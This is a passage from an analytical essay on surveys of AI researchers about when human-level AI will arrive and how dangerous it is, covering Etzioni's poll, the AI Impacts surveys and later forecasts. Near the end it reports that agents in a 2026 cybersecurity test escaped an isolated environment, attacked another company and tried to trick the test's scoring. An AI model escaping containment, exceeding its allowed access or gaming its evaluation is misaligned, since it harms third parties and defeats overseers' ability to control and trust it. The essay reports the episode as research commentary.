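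That argument holds only if people answer consistently, and not all of them do. In the earlier survey, more respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" than ticked "never" at any of the three probability marks. People may therefore be more likely to deny that such machines are possible when asked directly than when asked for probabilities.

The difference in samples is harder to judge, because PT-AI gives the number of "never" answers only for all four groups together, 28 at the 90 per cent mark. If seven of those came from TOP100, the share was 24 per cent in that group, almost the same as among the Fellows, and 15 per cent in the other three groups combined. A gap of that size between senior researchers and a sample made up mostly of conference participants would not be surprising. But nothing published suggests that TOP100 was unusually doubtful, and its members who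 gave a year for a 90 per cent chance gave slightly earlier ones than the sample as a whole.

At least one person, Russell, took part in both surveys. In a comment on the earlier one, he called progress rapid and wrote that the field needed "to take itself seriously".

The more capable machine is the best-supported explanation. The organisers of the 2006 Dartmouth conference asked their audience several multiple-choice questions on the same day, each allowing only one answer, and the share answering "never" depended heavily on the target. It was 14 per cent for understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, 21 per cent for understanding its basic mental steps well enough, and 41 per cent for machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The number of voters ranged from 89 to 123, so not exactly the same people answered each question, and the choice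 of dates also varied. Even so, the share almost tripled within one audience.

Comments from both surveys show why someone might accept HLMI but reject superintelligence. Pei Wang, who works on artificial general intelligence, thought it was achievable but would not necessarily match people in most professions, because a machine's experience would differ so much from a human's. Bishop accepted that machines might surpass people in narrow jobs such as piloting military drones, but he could not seriously imagine them having the broader understanding needed to combine many such skills. One of Etzioni's Fellows, quoted by BioEdge, similarly said that single-purpose programs sometimes excel, but that the world "is not neatly compartmentalized into single-problem questions".

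Dietterich had a different reason. He could see a market for machines that gather the world's information to advise people, but did not see who would have an incentive to build HLMI with broad freedom to act. A Fellow who thought this way might also answer "never".

A harder target does not always lead people to say "never". At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, 21 participants gave 2030 as the year by which a machine would have a 50 per cent chance of passing a third-grade school exam. They gave 2040 for the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize, only 15 years after the school exam. The Fellows were probably more like the Dartmouth audience, which included many prominent AI researchers, than like these enthusiasts.

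The best guess is that the more capable machine accounts for much of the excess and the single answer for some of it, while the effect of the sample is unknown. "Similar" is a fair description of the two surveys, but "entirely consistent" overstates their agreement. The results can be reconciled, but only with assumptions about why so many Fellows said "never", and Dafoe and Russell's reply does not discuss why they did.

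### The claim about a 15 per cent chance of harm

Dafoe and Russell also wrote that more than half of "the respondents" saw at least a 15 per cent chance that HLMI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Their previous sentence is about the 100 most cited AI researchers, so "the respondents" must be the 29 from TOP100 who answered. A hurried reader could think the phrase means all 170 respondents.

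"More than half" means at least 15 of the 29 TOP100 respondents. The published mean of 21 per cent for the two bad outcomes does not show whether that many gave a probability of 15 per cent or more. Three respondents who were nearly certain of a bad outcome could have produced that mean even if the other 26 had all given less than 15 per cent.

Answers to questions like this often include many small figures and a few large ones. An exponential distribution has that shape, and under it the share of people who give at least 15 per cent is *e* to the power of −15 ÷ mean. That share is 49 per cent, just short of a majority, for TOP100, whose mean was 21, and 62 per cent for the whole sample, whose mean was 31. The claim would then be fairly safe for all 170 respondents, but about as likely to be false as true for the 29 whom Dafoe and Russell seem to have had in mind. The true distribution may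 have had a different shape.

They may well have counted the individual answers, since Dafoe had a post at Bostrom's institute and 15 per cent is an odd threshold to choose without looking at the data. That figure could be the median answer, in which case at least half of the respondents gave 15 per cent or more. Müller and Bostrom said they were putting the raw data on the PT-AI website, but its current results page only refers readers to their paper. The claim is plausible, but the published figures do not establish it.

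Even if Dafoe and Russell are right about the majority, it is weaker evidence of a threat to humanity than it sounds, because most of TOP100's 21 per cent was for "on balance bad". A respondent who gave 14 per cent to mass unemployment and 1 per cent to extinction would count towards that majority.

### The claim that 75 per cent think superintelligence inevitable

The 75 per cent in Dafoe and Russell's alternative headline is the upper limit on the share of Fellows who considered superintelligence "inevitable", since nobody who did would tick "never". The share could be as low as zero, because a Fellow who saw a 45 per cent chance that superintelligence would never come and a 55 per cent chance that it would come after 2041 would also have ticked "more than 25 years" and been counted in the 75 per cent.

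The wording of the poll also encouraged Fellows to give a date. Etzioni asked when people would achieve superintelligence, which assumes that they will, and a Fellow who was unsure could say so only by rejecting the premise altogether.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents could express their doubts more precisely. At most 142 of the 170, or 83.5 per cent, gave a year by which they thought HLMI 90 per cent likely. Even they allowed a one in ten chance that it would not arrive by then, so they had not called human-level machines inevitable, let alone superintelligent ones.

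## The 2016 survey of machine-learning authors

Between Etzioni's poll in March 2016 and his article about it that September, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, surveyed a larger group of researchers with Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They asked about the dangers of advanced AI as well as when it would arrive. They contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning, and 352 (21 per cent) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016 (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*).

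When Dafoe and Russell replied to Etzioni in November, Dafoe was an author of a newer survey on danger than the one they cited, but their readers could not have seen its results. AI Impacts dates its results page 14 December 2016, and an older copy gives June 2016. Neither date reliably shows when the results came out, because the page's summary of findings comes from *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017), a post published on 8 June 2017. Grace wrote there that the main results had gone online "recently" and apologised for the delay, which she put down to academic publishers' preference for unpublished findings. The preprint dates from May 2017, so the results probably became public then. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2018 under the label *Viewpoint*.

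*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* was the 16th most discussed article of 2017 according to Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research. Its abstract gives only forecasts of dates, so anyone who read no further missed the respondents' answers about the dangers of AI.

The team had ties to one side of the dispute. Grace and Salvatier listed MIRI as their affiliation on the questionnaire, the team thanked Bostrom in the paper for inspiring the work, and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy supported it. But the invitation did not mention the survey's topic, and MIRI appeared only on the questionnaire's closing page. In their letter, by contrast, Müller and Bostrom had announced a book about the dangers of superintelligence.

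### Answers on danger

In this survey, HLMI meant machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. When respondents divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, the median answers were 20 per cent for "extremely good", 25 for "on balance good", 20 for neutral, 10 for "on balance bad" and 5 for "extremely bad". The survey's example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction.

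These figures add up to only 80 per cent because each is the median answer for a separate outcome. For the same reason, the sum of the last two, 15 per cent, may not be the median chance that respondents gave to a bad result. Suppose three respondents give "on balance bad" 2, 10 and 30 per cent, and "extremely bad" 20, 0 and 5 per cent. The medians are 10 and 5, but the respondents' totals are 22, 10 and 35, so the median total is 22.

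Alexander discussed the results on Slate Star Codex in June 2017 and ended with a joking disclosure that Grace was his girlfriend. He misprinted the neutral figure as 40 per cent, which makes the five medians add up to 100. He also thought the answers resembled those of Müller and Bostrom's TOP100, but the TOP100 figures are means, not medians. The survey's median of 5 per cent for the worst outcome and the TOP100 mean of 8 per cent could come from the same spread of opinion or from quite different ones.

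A median of 5 per cent means that at least half of those who answered gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance or more. That is difficult to reconcile with the headline on Etzioni's article, at least for this group of experts. But they typically thought good outcomes much more likely than bad ones. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, charted the individual answers of 355 researchers. She remarked that quotations from big names are hard to interpret without knowing how many big names there are in total, which was the main weakness of the lists that Naam and Alexander had compiled.

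Respondents doubted that superintelligence would arrive very soon after HLMI. They gave a median chance of 10 per cent that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1 to 25 per cent. The median chance that this would happen within 30 years of HLMI was 50 per cent, the same as TOP100's.

Respondents were more favourable to the argument for an intelligence explosion, which held that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. About 29 per cent thought this likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent gave it a roughly even chance and 50 per cent thought it unlikely. Alexander could not see why the argument was so much more popular than the forecast. It may be that some respondents accepted the argument but gave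 the forecast a low probability, because technological progress could speed up without machines surpassing people at every profession within two years.

Forty-eight per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, and 12 per cent wanted less. (The figures in the paper's table add up to 47 and 11, presumably because of rounding.) Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Their examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret, policy research on the public benefits of AI, and work on existential risk, so a respondent who cared only about reliable driverless cars could have wanted more of it.

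The paper lists this result under the statement "Society should prioritize research aimed at minimizing the potential risks of AI", which is stronger than the answers support. Slightly less than half of the respondents wanted an increase, and even a large majority would have shown only what researchers prefer.

### Important, but less valuable to work on now

Grace and colleagues also showed respondents Russell's 2014 passage on badly specified objectives, then asked them three questions. The table gives all the answers, with a pair of columns for each question.

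| Does it point at an important problem? | | Value of working on it today, compared with other AI problems | | Difficulty, compared with other AI problems | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% | Much easier | 7% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% | Easier | 19% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% | As hard | 42% |
| Very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% | Harder | 23% |
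| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% | Much harder | 10% |

The paper shortens the answer "very important" to "important", which makes the 34 per cent of respondents who chose it look less concerned than they were. The original wording is in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*.

Altogether, 70 per cent thought the problem at least moderately important, and 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Many people must therefore have held both opinions. If the same people answered both questions, the smallest possible overlap is

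70 + 63 − 100 = 33 per cent

and the largest is 63 per cent. The true figure is probably close to the minimum. It would be exactly 33 per cent if the 30 per cent who denied that the problem was important all rated work on it as less valuable, which one would expect of them. On that assumption, about a third of all respondents, and nearly half of those who accepted that the problem was important, thought researchers could do more good elsewhere for the time being. For those who called it very important or more, the overlap could be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent.

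These opinions are compatible. A researcher who finds a problem "moderately important" might still rank it below the average problem in the field. The question was also about the value of work "today", so someone who agreed with Russell about the danger and with Ng about the timing would answer this way. The answers on difficulty add little, since a researcher might put off an easy problem because it can wait, or a hard one because nobody knows how to begin.

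Grace and Alexander read the same figures differently. Grace saw "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of arguments for AI safety, and noted that a third of respondents thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others. Alexander concluded that large minorities or small majorities accepted the arguments, but that very few thought the matter urgent. His summary fits the table better, because Russell and Bostrom wanted people to conclude that work should start soon, and only 8 per cent rated the work as more valuable than other research.

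Alexander also tried to estimate how many researchers believed that AI might be soon, superintelligent and hostile. He multiplied three shares:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 14 per cent

The 0.7 is the share who thought Russell's problem important, and the 0.4 is his estimate of the share who thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not. He acknowledged that he did not have individual answers and was assuming that these beliefs were unrelated. The 0.5, meant to be the share of experts who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of HLMI within ten years, is a clearer mistake because he took it from an average forecast, which a few very confident people can raise. When Grace and colleagues asked directly for the chance within ten years, the median answer was 1 per cent.

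### How the wording changed the forecasts

The answers about dates are mainly useful here as a test of how much a survey's wording can affect its results. Each respondent who was forecasting HLMI gave three points, such as the years by which it would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, *F*ᵢ(*t*), for the chance of HLMI within *t* years, and averaged the curves of all *N* people:

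*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

The average curve reaches 50 per cent after 45 years, in 2061. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which the questionnaire called "full automation of labor". Their average curve reaches 50 per cent after 122 years, in 2138.

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. Full automation therefore cannot come after HLMI, yet the forecast for it was 77 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap does not mean that individual respondents contradicted themselves, as Alexander suggested. But the survey assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs beforehand, and the wording must account for most of the gap.

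Grace and colleagues also varied whether respondents gave the number of years until a stated probability or the probability within a stated number of years. The medians for all four combinations are below.

| Median answer | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
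| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 3% |

The median respondent who gave years for HLMI put a 50 per cent chance on it within 40 years, but the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance within 40 years at only 30 per cent. Grace and colleagues found similar effects in all their prediction questions and did not know which format produces better forecasts, so they averaged the two. They did not average the HLMI forecast with the one for full automation, and a reader who sees only the 45-year figure for HLMI would not know that the other forecast exists.

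The order of the questions may explain much of the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation. Respondents asked about full automation first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines would master, and estimated when that would happen. The median for a 50 per cent chance was 100 years for this last job and 90 for full automation, so respondents seem to have based their forecast for all jobs on the hardest one they could think of. Those who went straight to HLMI, without this prompt, may have overlooked the hardest tasks, or the prompt may have made the other group too pessimistic.

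In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a later essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander argued that many respondents made up an opinion on the spot. He compared them to Americans in a 2010 poll, who were more likely to support military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". The survey respondents' own accounts partly support him. A third said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when HLMI would arrive, though 39 per cent said they had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

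This is a serious problem for any poll that asks one question in one form. Suppose a journalist had asked these researchers whether human-level AI was more likely than not within 60 years. Judging by the medians, most would have said yes if the journalist described it as machines that can do every task, and no if the journalist had first taken them through a list of jobs. Either result could have supported a confident headline, and nobody could have detected the problem from the answers.

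Different wording would probably not have changed Etzioni's main result, that most of the Fellows answered "more than 25 years" or "never". On every version of the 2016 survey's question, the median respondent thought that even human-level AI would probably not arrive within 20 years, and those who gave years put an even chance at 40 or 90 years, depending on the version. Different wording could well have changed how many Fellows chose "never", or how far beyond 25 years the others were thinking.

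The answers about danger need the same caution, because Grace and colleagues asked about the five outcomes and Russell's passage in only one wording each. The survey therefore can't show how much another wording would have changed those answers.

### What respondents thought other people misunderstood

Some respondents were also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. Of the 118 who responded, 74 described at least one misunderstanding. AI Impacts sorted the descriptions into categories, and some fitted more than one category.

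| Misunderstanding | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Underestimating the distance to human-level AI at the current rate | 13 |
| Expecting AI to control people or be in conflict with them | 11 |
| Overestimating the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
| Underestimating the distance to general, open-ended abilities | 9 |
| Expecting humans to become obsolete | 7 |
| Taking too much from fiction | 7 |
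| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
| Expecting sudden or surprising events | 5 |
| Thinking AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| Taking too much from poor reporting | 5 |
| Confusing intelligence with something else | 4 |
| Underestimating systemic social risks | 2 |
| Overestimating the distance to strong AI | 2 |
| Other ignorance of AI | 4 |
| Other | 12 |

The most common complaints were that people thought AI was more advanced, or closer to human ability, than it was. Ng and Brooks had made the same complaints in public. Only two respondents thought the public expected powerful AI to arrive later than it would. Complaints about sentience, and about confusing intelligence with something else, resemble what Etzioni and LeCun had said. Russell could have agreed with several of these complaints, since he too had denied that consciousness was the concern. The 11 respondents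 who objected to the idea of AI controlling people or coming into conflict with them came closer to rejecting his conclusion.

The question invited criticism of people's concerns, since it asked about misunderstandings behind those concerns and not behind a lack of concern. The answers are a good record of what annoyed researchers about the public debate, but a poor measure of how many thought the worry unfounded, because someone can be irritated by films about killer robots and still consider Russell's problem very important.

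Respondents may also have misjudged one another. More than half guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, though their forecasts varied enormously. A researcher who assumes that colleagues share her timeline will find it easy to speak for "the experts", as people on both sides of the 2016 dispute had done.

### Who answered

Grace and colleagues tried to limit non-response bias by keeping the survey to about 12 minutes and offering $250 to every tenth person who finished. They also compared public information about respondents and a random sample of 399 non-respondents. They described the differences as small, but this understates them. Respondents had 2,741 citations on average, compared with 4,528 for non-respondents. Respondents had also spent less time in the field (8.6 years since starting a doctorate, compared with 11.1), and a smaller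 share were women (5 per cent, compared with 10). None of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. The comparison covers 406 respondents, not 352, perhaps because it includes people who started the survey but did not finish it.

The sample's youth probably matters little for the dates, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. That also casts some doubt on the idea that Etzioni would get very different dates by asking more eminent people. Forecasts differed far more by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. On average, those who had studied in Asia expected an even chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The paper does not report whether citations or seniority predicted answers about danger, so the sample's youth could have affected those answers.

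People who replied may have cared more about safety than people who did not, but the difference would have to be large to overturn the main result. Among those who replied, 48 per cent wanted more safety research. The share among all 1,634 authors would fall below a quarter only if fewer than 19 per cent of those who did not reply wanted more.

The sample also represents only machine learning, not all of AI. Grace and colleagues compared their results with those of Walsh's survey, which had an almost identical question about HLMI. The median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2061 among Walsh's AI experts, 2065 among his roboticists and 2057 among the machine-learning authors. The similar dates are reassuring, but Grace and colleagues noted that the groups might still differ on other subjects.

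The results on safety also come from fewer than 352 people, because respondents saw random subsets of the questions. One page of the questionnaire had three versions, and the 118 people who responded about misunderstandings are almost exactly a third of the total. Another page seems to have had two versions, one with Russell's passage and the other with the question about priority for safety research. If each version went to half of the respondents, about 176 people answered the priority question, and the figure of 48 per cent wanting more safety research has a margin of error of about 7 points, before any bias from non-response. Grace, Stewart and colleagues later surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

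### Whether a 5 per cent answer means anything

Grace found it especially notable that scientists gave their own project a 5 per cent chance of outcomes about as bad as human extinction. She added that this "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something". People have little practice distinguishing a one in twenty chance from one in a thousand, and they tend to write round numbers. When given five boxes, they may also feel they should put something in each. A respondent who regards extinction as barely possible might enter 5 because 0 seems too certain.

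The survey contains evidence for this objection. The median chance of human-level AI within 20 years was 10 per cent under one wording of the question and 0.01 per cent under the other. If the answers about extremely bad outcomes depend as much on wording, the true level of concern could be far below 5 per cent, or above it.

The objection does not apply to answers that involved no probabilities, such as the ratings of how important Russell's problem was. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents rated it very important or higher. These ratings are better evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously, though they do not show how likely anyone thought it was. Russell asked only for a possibility that was more than infinitesimal, and one chance in 2,000 would meet that standard as well as one in 20. But the difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding how much research money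 to move from other work.

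## Later surveys and how the 2016 forecasts have fared

Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey in the summer of 2022, in October 2023 and in December 2024. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) report that the questions hardly changed. HLMI had the same strict definition as in 2016. The answers therefore show whether researchers who came to expect human-level AI sooner also came to think it more dangerous.

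| | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents analysed | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Even chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI (median) | 5% | 5% | – |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI (mean) | 14% | 9% | – |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment (median) | 5% | 5% | 10% |

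The 2022 survey went to authors from the same two conferences as in 2016. For 2023 the team added four venues, including the AAAI conference. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues gave similar answers to the rest. The results of the 2024 survey came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the team removed people invited by mistake.

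The response rate has halved since 2016, so non-response bias is now a bigger worry. The team also thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

### Dates and danger moved separately

Between 2016 and 2022, the combined forecast for HLMI moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next fourteen months or so, which included the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Wording still had a large effect. In 2023, respondents asked to name years gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it an even chance within 34. But even 34 years is shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022, so wording alone does not explain the change.

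Over the same fourteen months, the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad result fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who gave it at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The 2022 figures come from only 559 people, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner without becoming more pessimistic about it, which is good evidence for Dafoe and Russell's complaint that a poll about when HLMI will arrive can't replace one about how dangerous it will be.

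Portfolio reports answers from December 2024 to a different question, about the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents did not have to assume that HLMI would exist, and the question covers a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. The median answer doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

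Round numbers probably explain the difference. Many people answer 5 or 10, so the median jumps from one to the other once just over half of respondents give 10 or above. Across the three versions of the question in 2023, about 47 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in 2024. A shift of four or five percentage points is a real change if the samples are comparable, but it is much smaller than a doubling suggests.

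Neither median describes a consensus. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the main version of the question in 2023 and found that the middle 90 per cent ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The people who did not reply may also hold different views. If they were half as likely as respondents to give a probability of at least 10 per cent, the share doing so among everyone invited in 2024 would be about 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent of respondents.

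Other surveys found less concern. Grace and colleagues summarise several of them:

- In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning authors, whose median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent.
- In 2022, 36 per cent of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.
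- In a forecasting tournament the same year, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38 per cent.

Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. That is consistent with a median estimate of 10 per cent, because someone can think a catastrophe possible and still worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent said AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

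Support for safety research has grown. In 2016, just under half of respondents wanted society to give it more priority, compared with 70 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in 2024. The share who called Russell's problem very important or higher rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 54 per cent in 2023, though respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Respondents in 2024 disagreed about what speed of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34 per cent chose faster progress, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current speed.

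### The forecasts and Etzioni's horizon

The most recent forecast is an even chance of HLMI by 2042, about a year after March 2041, Etzioni's cut-off for the "foreseeable horizon". In 2016, the researchers' combined forecast was 20 years past that cut-off.

But superintelligence requires more than HLMI. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. The combined HLMI forecast that year was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. Spreading the probability evenly between those points, as in the comparison of the two earlier surveys, gives about a 9 per cent chance of superintelligence by March 2041, compared with 8 per cent for TOP100. Moving the 50 per cent date for HLMI to 2042, with nothing else changed, raises the 2023 estimate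 to about 10 per cent.

These figures are rough because they combine an average forecast with median answers. They suggest that someone with typical views in 2024 would still have placed superintelligence after 2041, mainly because researchers expect a long gap between HLMI and anything far beyond it. Etzioni's finding about dates has held up better than one would expect from the change in the HLMI forecast.

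The AAAI Fellows' 2016 forecast may not hold for much longer. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of those who answered, 12.7 per cent put superintelligence more than 25 years away, compared with 67.5 per cent of the AAAI Fellows. The gap is very large, but the comparison is loose. Anyone who had contributed to a paper or preprint on AI could take part in the Cybernews survey, and it asked about systems that considerably surpass the best experts in "a wide range of fields", a less demanding standard than Bostrom's "practically every field". In the same survey, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

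### Four tasks from 2016

The respondents in 2016 also estimated when AI would be able to do much narrower tasks. Some of those dates have passed, so we can check those forecasts, though not yet a forecast for 2042. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to do it and succeed in less than a year. The exact terms matter because a system can come close to a task without meeting them.

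One task was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of doing this by 2051, 35 years after the survey. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. The result was self-reported, and the problems had been public for nearly a year. The start-up Axiom tried the December 2025 paper just after students had sat it. Its program proved all 12 results in a form that a computer can check, although it took longer than the official time on some of them. The median forecast was about 25 years too late, an error as long as the horizon Etzioni used.

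Respondents did better on school essays. The task was to write an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, and the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of doing this by around 2026. ChatGPT could write such essays by the end of 2022. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essay questions. The plagiarism detectors of 2016 compared a text with existing ones, so a newly written essay would pass. Software that tries to recognise AI writing came later and was not part of the 2016 task. By the 2016 criteria, the forecast was three or four years too late.

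The forecast for the video game *StarCraft II* shows why the exact terms matter. Respondents gave an even chance that within six years a program would beat the best players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. But it received game information through a special interface instead of watching the screen, and it was not reliably better than the very best professionals. AlphaStar came close to meeting the terms three years early, but no published result since then has clearly met them.

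Robotics also progressed more slowly than expected. Respondents in 2016 gave even odds that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. In October 2023, a later group of respondents thought this still hadn't happened but probably would within ten years. Companies have since shown robots folding clothes, but their filmed demonstrations do not establish that the robots can match a shop worker's speed and quality.

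Four tasks out of dozens are too few to give an error rate, but they show that researchers could be wrong by decades about a well-defined target in their own field, and in both directions. Although AI had improved since 2016, the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with that year's forecasts.

A newer survey suggests that expertise in AI still gives no clear advantage in forecasting it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median AI expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. It is not yet known which group was closer.

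### Etzioni's warning signs

Etzioni proposed in 2020 that people should stop arguing about dates and watch for evidence. Writing again in MIT Technology Review that February, he asked what would alert the world that superintelligence was near, and called such signs canaries in the coal mine. He excluded victories at games like Go, because people had done most of the work of framing the problem. He also excluded the full Turing test, since a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. He named four signs that should come earlier:

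- programs that formulate their own learning problems, as a person does when deciding what to practise
- fully self-driving cars
- AI doctors that can handle the whole range of a physician's work, including talking to patients
- success in limited versions of the Turing test, such as conversations that need everyday knowledge of people and objects

He argued that if one of these canaries collapsed, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design off switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. Until one did, he thought Ng was right to compare the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

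The list improves on the 2016 poll because it ties concern to observable events, and Etzioni would have had to change his mind if they occurred. It also accounts for Ng's point, since researchers who wait for a sign will know more about the systems they have to control. But Etzioni gave no evidence for "ample time". He didn't estimate how long researchers would have after a sign, or how long they would need to develop a reliable method of control. The Putnam forecast is a reason not to trust anyone's guess about how fast AI will advance.

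By 2026 the signs had given a mixed answer.

| Sign | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limited Turing tests | Passed |
| Self-driving cars | Partly met |
| Formulating learning problems | Disputed |
| AI doctors | Not met |

Chatbots can now hold conversations that voice assistants could not in 2020. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, judges talked for five minutes to a person and a program, and mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a character. Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within set areas. Programs discuss symptoms and suggest diagnoses, but none does a doctor's whole job.

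Researchers disagree about whether the first sign on Etzioni's list has appeared. The nearest question in the Cybernews survey was whether AI can speed up its own research and development, with each version helping to build a better one with little human involvement. About 26 per cent of respondents said that it already can, 21 per cent expected it within two years and 35 per cent in three to 25 years. Etzioni had pictured a canary's collapse as an event that everyone would notice, but researchers can disagree about this one even when they look at the same systems.

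If the conversational sign appeared in 2023, that year's survey gives one estimate of how much time was left. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047, which most people would call ample time, and a 10 per cent chance by 2027, about four years away. Whether Etzioni was right about the time left therefore depends on how much weight one gives to the 10 per cent chance, and someone planning for a catastrophe would weigh it heavily.

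Etzioni's four signs are also all about skill, and none would show that a system had started to get around its operators. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to trick it. These agents were nowhere near superintelligent, and people had set them to work. But the episode counts against Etzioni's 2014 view that worrying about clever machines means confusing intelligence with autonomy. Engineers have since built systems that pursue a goal through many steps, and these agents pursued a test score in a way nobody had asked for.

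Etzioni did not change his mind when chatbots improved. In June 2023 he told the New York Times that "hypothetical" was a polite word for his view of talk about existential risk. The next year he started TrueMedia, a non-profit that helped journalists identify political deepfakes, which fits his long-held view that people should attend to the harms AI is already doing.

### Field's survey of reasons for doubt

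The AI Impacts surveys record how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, but not why they disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked machine-learning researchers and engineers about the common objections. He emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded, about 10 per cent. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, but he also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers on his own fellowship programme in Cambridge. About 9 per cent of the respondents worked on safety. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

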